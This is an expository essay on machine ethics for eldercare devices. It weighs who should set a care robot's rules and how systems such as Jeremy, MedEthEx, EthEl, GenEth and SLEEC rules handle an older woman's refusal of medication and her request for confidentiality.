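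Her objection is stronger for the tablet than for the car. An automated car puts strangers at risk, so they need a common rule about how it treats them, but the tablet's reminders can differ from one house to the next without harming the neighbours. Public opinion is therefore more useful where a rule has to be the same for everyone, such as one about which alarms a publicly funded emergency service should answer. It could also break a tie when experts disagree about such a rule.

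Some researchers have asked the public about a refusal much like the woman's. In an online survey in the United States, 223 respondents considered a patient, Annie, who would not take her medicine. The researchers varied the consequences of her refusal across eight conditions, from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. Respondents judged twelve things a robot might do. Six concerned her privacy, from taking no action to messaging people on a list she could not change, and six concerned her autonomy, from accepting her decision to restraining her and giving the medicine by force.

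Respondents first ranked the actions by how intrusive they were. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.64 for autonomy and only 0.37 for privacy. They then chose which actions were permissible. For about half the combinations of action and condition, more than three quarters of them gave the same answer. The researchers derived five rules:

- The robot should always repeat the request.
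- It should never restrain the patient.
- When the condition is acute schizophrenia, it should always take some action.
- When the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and tell the doctor, a trusted person chosen by the patient, or both.
- When the condition is less severe, it should never constrain her autonomy.

Respondents did not agree about minor intrusions on privacy when the condition was less severe, and the woman's request about her daughter may well be such a case. Their median age was 34, so they also differed from her in age. The scenario gave no reason for Annie's refusal, and two of the three most severe conditions were severe depression and acute schizophrenia, so some respondents may have doubted Annie's capacity to decide. The survey is good evidence that few people would accept a robot that used force, but weak evidence that a robot should tell anyone about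 a competent woman's refusal.

### The people involved in care

Misselhorn (2019) appeals to normative individualism, the view that moral decisions must be justifiable in terms of the concerns and interests of the people they affect. In care, these are the people who need care, their relatives and their caregivers. She thinks the most direct way to take account of their concerns is to ask them. They also know more about daily care than the general public does.

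Much of the earlier evidence comes from ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a mobile robot called Care-O-bot as a companion for older people at home. For this project, Sorell and Draper proposed an order of values that put the user's autonomy first, ahead even of safety and social contact. Researchers then presented scenarios to 123 participants in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Some groups were made up of older people, some of relatives and other unpaid carers, and some of professional carers. According to the summary by Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, participants confirmed the priority of autonomy except where safety was at risk.

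In the discussions, participants usually looked for a compromise first, such as letting the user change the time of a prompt. If no compromise was possible, older people tended to think that the user's wishes should prevail, while professional carers were less willing to defer to them. In one scenario, a man often fell and did not want the robot to alert anyone. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help if he stayed on the floor, whatever he had said, although he might choose whom it called. Participants were much more reluctant to let relatives see medical information. The researchers had written the scenarios around values they already thought important, so the groups had less opportunity to raise others.

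Zhong and Schmiedel's own study involved 23 people at a nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The planned robot would find residents, remind them about therapy and accompany them to it. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants first described what mattered to them at each step, then chose the three most important values for each task from 14 cards. The researchers also held two focus groups, one for staff and a bystander and one for residents, who saw some of the interactions demonstrated with a real robot.

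When a resident refused therapy, every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before it gave up. But all the groups agreed that the final decision should be hers, and in this sense they ranked autonomy above care. The caregivers made an exception for residents who wanted to walk back to their rooms alone and could not judge the danger. One said that in such a case "safety comes first". Because this view concerned residents with impaired judgement and came from the people responsible for their safety, it does not show that all the groups would put a competent person's safety ahead of her choice.

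The groups' interests differed over what the robot should report. Therapists wanted it to tell them about refusals so that they could intervene. Caregivers generally accepted that conversations with the robot should be confidential, except for information about a resident's physical and psychological condition. One resident said that trusting the robot meant being convinced that it would keep confidences. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff were watching them through the robot. The woman's request raises the same conflict, although she lives at home and no staff need to plan around her evening.

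Zhong and Schmiedel also describe a study by Kim and colleagues, who gave caregivers and medical staff two dilemmas. The groups reached similar decisions about an older person who ignored a robot's medication reminders. They differed over a camera that detected falls in the bathroom. Medical staff wanted to respect a request to stop filming at once, whereas caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job. The researchers then designed software that analysed the positions of a person's joints without storing the camera images. Asking the people involved led to a better design in this case, which may be more useful than learning which side had more support.

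None of these studies can justify giving the group authority over the individual. Only five of Zhong and Schmiedel's 23 participants were residents, so the people who wanted information about refusals could easily outvote the people who might refuse. Small qualitative studies also cannot establish how common a view is, but they are better at showing which values a designer has overlooked and where carers and users are likely to clash. Misselhorn uses such research in roughly this way. People involved in care help identify the relevant values, and each user then ranks them for her own device, which builds up her value profile.

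### The user and adaptive preferences

The moral avatar is based on letting the user set the ranking, but her stated wishes may not be a reliable guide to what she values. They may be adaptive preferences, which poor circumstances have lowered or distorted. Misselhorn gives the example of old people who believe that they do not deserve certain treatments, or even that they have no right to live because they are useless to society. A device that accurately learned such a person's ranking would help her neglect herself.

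Misselhorn recommends that researchers discuss such beliefs with older people in interviews and focus groups, rather than simply recording their answers or letting experts decide for them. She also starts from the capability approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which identifies what people need to be able to do and be to live well. These capabilities include bodily health, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. People have a moral claim to them even if they have stopped expecting them, so health stays on the list even when an old man thinks he deserves no treatment.

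This gives some protection while researchers are designing the device, but less afterwards, because a focus group held years earlier cannot show why this woman is refusing this tablet. The list also brings back some expert authority, since philosophers wrote it. That authority is limited as long as the list determines only what the device must be able to consider, and each user decides how much each item matters to her.

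Suspecting that a woman's refusal reflects an adaptive preference is a reason for the device to offer information or help, but not to override her, because almost any refusal can look distorted to someone who disagrees with it. Suppose she says that tablets are wasted on someone of her age. The device could tell her why her doctor prescribed this one and offer to arrange a conversation with the doctor. If she says instead that the tablet makes her dizzy at night, there is no sign of distortion, and the device could suggest asking whether she can take it at another time. A designer who let suspicion cancel her authority would be returning that authority to the experts.

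### Effects on other people

Misselhorn's argument for the user's authority applies only where other people's claims are secondary. She also says a care system should disregard a user's preference for insulting or injuring people or animals, even if acting on it would add to the user's wellbeing. It is hard to decide when other people's claims stop being secondary. The user cannot be the only judge, because she could then dismiss any claim that was inconvenient to her.

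Refusing a tablet can fall on either side of the limit, depending on who is put at risk. If the woman skips a tablet for high blood pressure, the main risk is to her own health. If she still drives and the tablet prevents seizures, a missed dose could endanger strangers. The limit also applies to other people's privacy. All the relatives in Zhong and Schmiedel's study disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family. However the woman ranks her own values, she cannot authorise her device to discuss her daughter's affairs with visitors.

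Her daughter's worry is an effect too, but worry alone cannot give her a say over the tablet, or nobody with an anxious child could keep a medical secret. The work she does for her mother gives her a better claim. In the ACCOMPANY scenario, the man's falls made extra work for his daughters-in-law, and one professional carer thought he should have to accept an alarm if he wanted support at home. People who help can set terms for their own help. The daughter could decline to be the emergency contact unless the device tells her about falls, and her mother could agree or choose someone else. But the daughter could not arrange with the manufacturer to receive the reports without her mother's knowledge. Even an open agreement puts pressure on a woman who has nobody else to ask, so it should cover only what the helper needs to know.

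### Dividing the decisions

No single candidate should write all the rules, but a designer can assign different questions to different people.

| Question | Who settles it | For the woman's tablet |
|---|---|---|
| What must the device do or never do, whoever owns it? | Lawmakers, with particular attention to the safety and privacy of others | Whether any legal duty could require a disclosure, for instance because she drives |
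| What does a missed dose risk, and how soon? | The prescribing clinician | Whether one missed dose matters, and what she should do about the next one |
| How much do health, privacy and freedom from interruption count against each other? | The user | How often the device reminds her, and who may learn that she refused |
| What will a helper do, and on what terms? | The helper and the user together | Whether the daughter agrees to be called after a fall |
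| Which values can the device recognise, and how does it behave before the user has chosen? | The designer, after consulting older people, carers and ethicists | One reminder and no messages to relatives, until she decides otherwise |

The clinician's role is the easiest to extend by accident. A doctor who enters "high risk if missed" is supplying medical information, but one who enters "tell the family after two refusals" is also deciding how much the patient's privacy is worth. The device should therefore have separate settings for the risk and for what the device does about it, and only the patient should control the second. She can tell the device to stop mentioning the risk, but she cannot change the clinician's estimate of it.

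The legal limits need similar care, because a manufacturer might describe its own caution as a legal requirement. If the company wants the device to report refusals because it fears a lawsuit, it should tell the woman so before she buys the device, so that she can choose another.

If her tablet is for blood pressure and no legal duty applies, the device should accept her refusal and not tell her daughter. If the tablet prevents blood clots, the clinician's entry gives the device good reason to warn her more plainly and offer to call the doctor or pharmacist. She still decides whether to take the tablet, and a more serious risk to her own health does not by itself give her daughter a right to know.

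## Writing the rules and settling conflicts between them

After the user, her clinician and the law have decided what matters, a designer must put their decisions into a form a machine can apply in a particular situation. One approach adds up the good and bad effects of each action. Another scores each action against several duties and learns from settled cases which duty should prevail. A third sets out what the device must do in a given situation and lists the exceptions. Each can produce a definite response to the woman's refusal, but the responses may differ.

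### Adding up pleasure and suffering

Jeremy, the Andersons' early advice program, uses the simplest arithmetic. As Misselhorn describes it, the user enters the actions she is considering and the people each would affect. For each person, she rates the effect from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) and gives its probability as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Jeremy then recommends the action with the best balance of pleasure over suffering.

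Suppose someone asks Jeremy whether to tell the daughter about the tablet. Telling the daughter would probably distress the woman a great deal (0.8 × −2) and might please the daughter, who likes to know such things (0.5 × 1), for a total of −1.1. Keeping quiet would probably please the woman (0.8 × 1), with a small chance of upsetting the daughter if she found out (0.2 × −1), for a total of 0.6. Jeremy would advise keeping quiet. If a son and a sister would also be greatly relieved to hear about it (0.8 × 2 each), and would feel nothing if they weren't told, the total for telling the family rises to 2.1. Jeremy would then advise telling them, although nothing about the woman, her tablet or her request has changed.

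The Andersons came to doubt utilitarianism as a basis for machine ethics in care, mainly because of fairness. Misselhorn adds that the person entering the numbers may understate other people's suffering when she expects to gain. A designer can avoid both problems by counting only the user's wellbeing. Misselhorn thinks this is defensible for a home device that looks after one person, since most of the user's friends and relatives can look after themselves.

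Christopher Cloos's Utilibot works this way. Its user first fills in a questionnaire about her own and her family's medical history, her medicines and her habits. The robot then learns how changes in the home affect her vital signs. If it detects signs of a heart attack, it can ask about symptoms such as chest pain. In an emergency it might call an ambulance or give her aspirin.

If the woman declined her tablet, the Utilibot would compare the expected effects of reminding her again, calling the doctor and doing nothing. Her "no" would count only so far as it affected her health, for instance if arguing with a robot raised her blood pressure. Misselhorn objects that the project does not address how this monitoring fits with privacy, and she attributes the omission to the project's narrow focus on wellbeing. A designer could subtract a large penalty for any disclosure the user has forbidden.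 But the penalty would represent something other than health, so the designer might as well list privacy or autonomy as a separate consideration.

### Scoring a refusal on three duties

W. D. Ross thought people settle conflicts between prima facie duties by intuition. A machine cannot do that, so the Andersons looked for a rule that would reproduce ethicists' judgements in cases where ethicists agree. They took the idea from John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person formulates a principle that fits her considered judgements, tests it on further cases and revises the principle or the judgements until the two are consistent.

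Their first dilemma concerns a health worker whose competent adult patient rejects a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option receives a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment, with 0 where the duty is not involved.

Misselhorn considers a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. The patient understands the consequences, and the complications the drug would prevent are not too serious.

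| | Respect for autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Go on persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding each row gives 0 for accepting and +1 for persuading, so an unweighted sum would favor persuading the patient. The rule that the Andersons' software learned gives the opposite answer. In their wording, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. A fully autonomous decision is intentional, rests on enough understanding, and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of influences such as pain or irrational fear. This patient's refusal appears to be fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it.

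Misselhorn's shorter summary drops the condition about full autonomy. It permits going against the patient's decision whenever this violates his autonomy only slightly and he would otherwise suffer some harm. In her own example, persuasion scores −1 on autonomy, a slight violation, and accepting the refusal does some harm, so the summary would favour persuasion, which reverses the full rule's verdict. A designer should therefore review the rule that the device runs rather than a paraphrase of it.

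The software learned the rule by inductive logic programming, which infers general logical rules from examples. Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, illustrate it with a single duty that an action can satisfy (+1), violate (−1) or leave untouched (0). The difference between two actions on this duty therefore ranges from −2 to +2. The program starts with a rule that requires only a difference of at least −2, and so prefers every action to every other. It then raises this lower limit until the rule gives no wrong answers on the examples. One example and its mirror image are enough to raise the limit to −1. That limit still allows a difference of 0, where neither action is better, so the program needs more examples to reach the sensible limit of 1. When raising a limit would exclude a correct example, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

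For the treatment dilemma, there were only 18 possible cases in which one option was better than the other. The Andersons gave the program four of them, with reversed copies as examples of wrong answers, and the resulting rule classified the other 14 correctly. The result is neat but limited, because all 18 cases involve the same two options and three duties, and the correct answers came from an existing discussion in medical ethics that the Andersons assumed to represent a consensus. It shows that a short rule can summarise those judgements, but not how the rule would do with a new kind of problem, such as a patient who accepts the drug but doesn't want his wife to know what it is for.

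The Andersons built the rule into MedEthEx, an advice program for health workers. The worker answers questions about the case, and the program turns the answers into scores, applies the rule and displays a recommendation with a justification. The worker can ignore the recommendation. EthEl, their eldercare system, applies the same rule to reminders but acts on the result itself. It notifies an overseer where MedEthEx would recommend trying again to persuade the patient.

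### Deriving the duties from cases

In the treatment study, the Andersons chose the duties and the scale in advance, but their later program, GenEth, starts without either. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, enters cases and states which action is better in each. The program infers the duties from the features that the ethicist mentions, and prompts the ethicist for more detail when two cases contradict each other.

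Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this with a medication reminder that can either notify an overseer or stay silent. In the first case, the patient refuses his medicine and will come to harm if he does not take it on time. The ethicist says the device should notify the overseer. The program infers a duty to minimise harm, scoring notification +1 and silence −1.

In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist says the device should not notify. The only feature entered so far is benefit, which counts in favour of notifying. The program reports that one action cannot be better than another unless it does better on at least one duty, and prompts the ethicist for whatever is missing. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy and applies it to the first case too.

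In the third case, the medicine would remove debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist wants the overseer notified. On the existing scale, this case has the same scores as the second but the opposite answer. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2.

These cases produce a principle with three clauses. Write Δ for the first action's score on a duty minus the second action's score. The first action is preferable if:

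1. Δ(minimise harm) ≥ 1; or
2. Δ(maximise benefit) ≥ 3; or
3. Δ(minimise harm) ≥ −1, and Δ(maximise benefit) ≥ −3, and Δ(respect autonomy) ≥ −1.

The designer can apply this to the woman's tablet by treating notification as the first action and silence as the second.

| What the tablet does | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | No clause favours notifying; clause 3 favours silence |
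| Gives a considerable benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Clause 2 favours notifying |
| Prevents harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Clause 1 favours notifying |

The device reports her if a missed dose would harm her, but not if it would only make her a little less comfortable. Her request about her daughter makes no difference in either case, because the principle does not distinguish between overseers.

The ethicist can extend the principle with a fourth case. The benefit is small again, but the patient does not respond to the reminder at all, and the ethicist wants the overseer to know. This contradicts the second case until the ethicist adds the absence of interaction as a feature. The program then infers a duty to maximise interaction and adds a clause for it. A designer could add the woman's privacy in the same way, using two cases that differ only in whether the patient has asked the device not to tell the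 person it would notify.

### Checking the principle

The signs are easy to misread because the duty is to minimise harm, so a positive score means that an action prevents it. Anderson and Anderson show this in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* by giving each action a pair of scores. Notifying scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, silence scores −1 and +1, and subtracting the second pair from the first gives +2 and −2. Misselhorn reprints the first clause as a "harm difference" of at least 1. A programmer who took this to mean the amount of harm would build a device that preferred the more harmful action.

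The first clause also sets no limit on the loss of autonomy. If notifying scores better by 1 on harm, the device notifies, however firmly the patient objects. This departs from the treatment rule, under which a fully autonomous refusal stands whatever the harm. Anderson and Anderson say that their new principle gives equivalent answers for the reminder dilemma, and mention in a note that this dilemma needs a narrower range of autonomy scores. But the narrower range removes the protection, because it has no separate score for a fully autonomous refusal. The treatment rule would let the 82-year-old woman, who is of sound mind, decline a tablet that prevents harm, while the reminder principle would have the device tell someone.

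A designer can restore the protection by again scoring respect for a fully autonomous refusal at +2 on autonomy and going against it at −1, a difference of 3. The designer would limit the first two clauses to cases where the loss of autonomy is at most 2, and add a clause favouring any action that scores at least 3 higher on autonomy. The device would then not report the woman's refusal even when the tablet prevents harm, but it could still notify someone when a patient refuses out of panic.

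The third clause has a different problem, because it can make each of two actions preferable to the other. For example, a reminder with a short explanation and a plain reminder might score the same on harm and autonomy, while the explanation does the woman 2 points more good. The explained reminder is then preferable to the plain one, but the plain one is also preferable to the explained one, because a loss of 2 on benefit is within the clause's limit of 3. Anderson and Anderson treat mutual preference as equality, so this is not a logical contradiction, but it is a poor result because the explained reminder is better on benefit and no worse on anything else.

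Two clauses can also favour opposite actions. If notifying scores 1 better than silence on harm and 2 worse on autonomy, clause 1 favours notifying and clause 3 favours silence. This cannot happen in the Andersons' own cases, because the two actions' scores mirror each other, so every difference is even. The conflict becomes possible if someone scores silence −1 on harm and notification 0, which is a natural way to describe a message that arrives too late to help. The Andersons say they want future versions to handle such asymmetries.

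A device with more than two actions may not be able to rank them consistently. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, write that a principle can define a transitive order, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The three-clause principle does not guarantee this. If actions A, B and C score −1, 0 and +1 on harm and are otherwise equal, A counts as equal to B and B as equal to C, but C is strictly better than A. A program that sorts the actions by comparing neighbours might put A, the most harmful, at the top, depending on their starting order.

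All these faults arise because the learning program tightens each limit only as far as its examples require, so the limits stay loose wherever no example has tested them. The Andersons accept that verdicts on untested cases are provisional. A designer who uses such a principle can add ties and one-point differences to the training cases, and test the principle on every possible combination of scores before the device is used with patients. With three duties and short scales, a computer can check them all almost instantly.

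### Harm that grows with time

EthEl adjusts its scores for a missed dose over time, because a tablet that is five hours late is usually more serious than one that is five minutes late. A doctor or another overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, and the number of hours before that harm occurs. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of taking the dose and how long it takes to lose that benefit. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the scores for reminding and notifying and lowers those for doing neither, and it acts once the rule favours action.

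The effect of these entries is easiest to see with the first clause of the GenEth principle. Suppose that a missed dose does at most one point of harm, which builds up evenly over ten hours. After five hours, half the harm has built up, so notifying scores +0.5 on harm and silence scores −0.5. The difference is then 1, and the device sends its message. If the doctor enters two points of harm instead, the message goes out after two and a half hours. A doctor who enters a higher figure to be safe therefore also makes the device break the woman's confidence sooner, perhaps without realising it.

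Anderson and Anderson's paper on healthcare agents describes an imagined day in an assisted living facility. A resident who is deep in conversation tells the robot that he will take his medicine later. The medicine is meant to make him more comfortable, so the robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. It returns to remind him again because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug. He ignores the reminder. The robot explains why another delay would be a problem, gets no answer and informs a nurse.

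Most people would probably find this behaviour acceptable, but the resident only postpones his medicine and then fails to answer. He never refuses it or asks the robot to keep quiet. The woman has done both, and her decision is still a decision, not an oversight, after more time has passed.

### Choosing among six actions

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, contains one complete decision for an eldercare robot with six possible actions, from charging its battery to notifying an overseer. They score each action on seven duties. Three of the duties, concerning harm, lack of interaction and the patient's immobility, score 0 for every action. The table below gives the scores for the other four, with a total added for comparison.

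| | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The numbers fit a moment when a reminder is due, since only reminding honours a commitment. Charging, reminding and looking for a task all total −1, so the totals alone cannot determine what to do. The robot chooses to remind. The slides don't state the principle behind this choice, but part of it can be inferred from the scores. Reminding scores 2 higher on commitments than the other two actions, but 2 lower than charging on readiness and 2 lower than looking for a task on the patient's good. At these sizes, then, giving a promised reminder outweighs either charging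 the battery or looking for another way to be useful.

The robot recalculates the scores from ten things it can perceive, including whether it has reminded the patient and whether she has refused or ignored a warning. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running the approach in both a simulated and a physical robot. If the woman used this robot, her "no" would change the scores, but her request about her daughter would not, because none of the ten perceptions corresponds to it. The designer would have to add one and then decide how many points to deduct for breaking a confidence.

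### Too coarse, too rigid or unnecessary

Misselhorn first objects that the duties in the Andersons' approach are too coarse. Beneficence and nonmaleficence don't distinguish physical health from psychological wellbeing, though taking a tablet can improve one while worsening the other. She also lists dignity, self-esteem, social contact, enjoyment, play and intimacy, and doubts that a designer can fit them all into three duties or weigh them against each other numerically.

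GenEth addresses part of this objection, because an ethicist can add a feature whenever two cases with the same scores seem to need different answers. But the program cannot prompt for a missing feature unless someone enters a case that shows it is missing. For example, a panel that never considers a patient with a worried daughter will not discover that it needs a duty of confidentiality.

Probability raises a similar difficulty. A certain headache and a very small chance of a stroke might both receive 1 point of harm. In their 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson hold that time and probability affect the value of a feature but are not features themselves, and they leave both to the part of the system that supplies the scores. This keeps the principle short, but it leaves a difficult ethical judgement to whoever sets the scores, usually long before the situation arises.

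The other objection is that the rule is too rigid, since the finished device applies it to every user alike. (Misselhorn also objects to the experts' authority, but the rule would still be rigid if patients had chosen the training cases.) To adapt the device to the woman's value profile, the designer has to let her ranking change the limits in the clauses. Giving autonomy a higher score for a user who cares about it more makes no difference under the GenEth principle once harm is involved, because clause 1 does not use the autonomy score.

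A utilitarian might reply that the clauses are unnecessary because a weighted sum gives the same answers. For the reminder cases, this is correct. One such sum multiplies the difference on harm by 2, the difference on benefit by 1 and the difference on autonomy by 1.5, and the device notifies if the total is positive. A small benefit gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the device does not notify. A considerable benefit gives 4 − 3 = 1 and a prevented harm gives 4 − 3 = 1, so it notifies in both cases. With a weight of 1 for interaction, the case of the patient who does not respond also scores 1. The sum matches all four of the ethicist's answers, and unlike the clauses, it can never produce an inconsistent ranking.

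The Andersons say they have formally proved that fixed weights cannot capture the relations between duties. Their treatment rule shows why. Suppose accepting a refusal scores 2 points more on autonomy than challenging it when the refusal is not fully autonomous, and 3 points more when it is, as in the antibiotic case. Slight harm counts 2 points in favor of challenging, and severe harm 4. Under the rule, even slight harm is enough to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous, so harm must have a greater weight than autonomy. But then 4 points of harm outweigh 3 points of autonomy, so the worker would also have to challenge a fully autonomous refusal when the harm is severe. The rule forbids this, so no fixed weights can reproduce the rule.

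A utilitarian can still get the right answers from a sum by changing the scores, for example by raising the penalty for violating a fully autonomous refusal from 3 points to 20. So the proof rules out only sums with evenly spaced scores. In practice, a designer has to decide somewhere that a competent refusal is different in kind from a panicked one. A reader can see that decision in a clause, whereas a score of 20 in a table of ones and twos looks like a typing error unless someone explains it.

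### Rules with exceptions

A designer can also do without numbers. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend and colleagues (2022) turn broad principles into rules about what a particular robot can detect and do. These SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules each have a trigger, a response and, where necessary, exceptions. In one example, a care robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. If the user is highly distressed, a further exception has the robot open the curtains anyway.

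For the woman's tablet, a designer might begin with this rule:

*When the user declines a dose, then tell nobody, unless she has agreed to have refusals reported.*

Under this rule, the device tells nobody that evening, because she has declined and has not agreed to any reports. People with no training in logic can read the rule and object to it, and nobody has to decide whether a broken confidence counts as 1 point or 2.

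Rules of this kind can still collide, often because different people wrote them for different reasons. Suppose that the manufacturer has added another:

*When a dose is two hours late, then notify the emergency contact within thirty minutes, unless the user has taken it.*

Each rule looks reasonable alone, but the two conflict if the woman declines her tablet at 8:00. The second rule takes effect at 10:00 and requires a message by 10:30. The first rule still forbids the message, and neither exception applies, so the device must break one of the rules. Testing each rule separately would miss this conflict, as would testing only evenings when she forgets her tablet or takes it late.

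Later tools look for such conflicts automatically. In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2023) describe a language for writing SLEEC rules with time limits, and translate the rules into a mathematical model that software can check for conflicts. The software can also find redundant rules, which require only what another rule already requires. A special rule about keeping quiet when the user declines a vitamin pill would be redundant here.

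The software can show that two rules conflict, but a person has to decide which should give way. Here the designer can resolve the conflict by extending the second exception to read "unless the user has taken it or declined it". The rule then covers only the user who has not responded, which is the same distinction that GenEth's ethicist had to draw between a patient who refuses and one who is silent. Even with consistent rules, the device can make a wrong disclosure if it mishears "not tonight" as silence.

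The weakness of this method is that people have to think of the exceptions in advance. If a case comes up that nobody foresaw, a conditional rule either doesn't cover it or applies when it shouldn't, whereas a weighted rule still gives an answer, though it may be a bad one. For a device with only a few actions, the list of exceptions can stay short enough for a user to read. A household robot that talks, carries and cleans may need so many exceptions that reading them no longer helps the user predict what it will do.

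### Bending a rule

People sometimes break a rule at work to help somebody. For example, a nurse may let a visitor stay past visiting hours because the patient is frightened. Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-Social Rule Bending in an Elder-Care Robot Environment*, apply this idea to care robots. The robot generally follows its rules but may temporarily set one aside when this serves the people concerned better. In their simulations, robots that could bend rules upheld values such as autonomy better than robots that could not, without sacrificing the user's wellbeing.

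These results show that the mechanism can work when a simulation supplies both the situations and the measure of success, but not that a robot could recognise the right occasions in a real home or that people would want it to try. People can also rely less on a rule if the device may make exceptions to it. If the woman knows that her device keeps refusals private except when it judges that telling someone would be kinder, she has reason to tell it less.

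The risk is much smaller when bending a rule makes the device interfere less. Suppose the device must repeat an unanswered reminder every fifteen minutes, and the woman is on the telephone with a friend whose husband has just died. If the tablet is not urgent, skipping two reminders does her almost no harm and spares her an intrusion. But if the device bends the rule about telling nobody, she cannot make the secret private again. A designer who wants some flexibility can therefore let the device relax the rules that require it to interrupt her, but let only her relax the rules that protect her confidence.

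## Finding out what the user values and wants

A device can adapt its rules to its user's priorities only if it can learn them. Elicitation means finding out a user's values or wishes by asking, by presenting choices, or by inferring them from what the user does or says. The resulting value profile has to guide the device when the user has given no instruction, so it must contain more than the user's last answer.

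### What a refusal can express

The woman's "no" could express a passing desire to stay in her chair, a stable preference for taking tablets at breakfast, or a value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory several recent studies use, defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. If she declines because she values running her own life, the same value will affect how she deals with her money, her visitors and her doctor.

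Values also differ from beliefs, as Yun, Su and Wang (2026) point out in *AI and My Values*. A woman who believes the tablet makes her dizzy may decline it because she values her health.

People have desires about their own desires too. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea central to his account of free will in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving. The woman might likewise feel reluctant to take her tablet and wish she gave in to that reluctance less often. Someone else might feel the same reluctance and be content with it.

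The device should respond differently to each of these attitudes. If her desire is a passing one, it can offer the tablet again when she gets up. If she has a stable preference about timing, it can suggest that she ask her pharmacist about a morning dose. A value should affect the device's behaviour well beyond the tablet. If she wishes she were less reluctant, she might welcome a firmer reminder.

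Watching the user for longer resolves only some of the uncertainty. If she refuses ten evening tablets but takes the same drug in the morning, the device has good evidence that timing matters to her. It still cannot tell whether she is content with her reluctance or wishes she didn't feel it. She would behave the same way in both cases, so the device has to ask her.

### From interviews to a value profile

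Misselhorn describes four steps for building a profile. First, researchers interview people who need care and list the values that matter to them, using the capability approach to organise the list. This list applies to every user of the device and does not yet include anyone's ranking of the values.

Second, researchers write scenarios in which these values conflict. In one of Misselhorn's examples, a user has not moved for some time, and the question is how soon and how obtrusively the device should intervene. In another, the device could constantly monitor the user's medical condition and report it to a hospital. The scenarios need a conflict because most people, if asked about health and privacy separately, would agree that both are important. For the woman, researchers might write a scenario about what the device should do in the hour after she declines a tablet.

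People may judge a scenario differently when it is about them. A reviewer suggested this to Misselhorn, who leaves the question to experiments. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites research in which people raised more abstract considerations about what is desirable when they were advising someone else. A designer who wants to know what the user would like should therefore write "you decline your tablet" rather than "Mrs Jones declines her tablet".

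Third, developers turn the scenarios into algorithms so that the device can recognise the same values in real situations. Misselhorn says least about this step, although it may be the hardest. In a scenario, it is given that the user is safe and wants peace and quiet, but a device in her living room has to infer this from its sensors and what she says.

The fourth step takes place in the user's home. During a training phase, the device presents scenarios with several options and infers from her choices which values she cares about most. Misselhorn considers text the most straightforward way to do this. If she ranks autonomy high and worries little about her health, the device will intervene less obtrusively than it would for someone with the opposite ranking.

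The device keeps revising the profile after training. The user can say whether its decisions suited her and can correct them at any time. The device also checks itself for faults, reports them to her, and switches itself off if they make it unsafe.

Learning from corrections may introduce a bias. The woman will probably complain about a reminder that annoys her, but she may never notice a helpful question that the device did not ask. If the device learns only from complaints, it will do less and less. A designer can compensate by having the device occasionally ask whether she would have liked more help.

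When Misselhorn published this procedure in 2019, she noted that nobody had yet carried it out. It is a plan for research and design, so it provides no evidence about how accurate the resulting profiles would be.

### The moral avatar

Misselhorn proposes a moral avatar, a device that would act on such a profile. She intends it for people who are physically too frail to live at home without support but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. They do not want to move into a care home, and they either cannot afford a human carer or do not want one in the house. They also lack the technical skill to set up a complex device according to their own values, so the device has to learn from their choices.

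This excludes people with cognitive impairment and care homes, where one device would serve many residents. The 82-year-old woman meets the mental requirement because she is of sound mind. Whether she needs an avatar depends on how much physical help she requires, since a reminder alone hardly justifies one.

Misselhorn thinks an avatar might protect a user's autonomy better than relatives or carers do, because they may be tempted to impose their own moral views. One objection draws on Immanuel Kant's view that choosing and acting on moral principles is the highest expression of autonomy. A person who hands moral decisions to a machine would then seem to give up part of her autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when the user cannot, and that working through the scenarios exercises the user's moral judgement.

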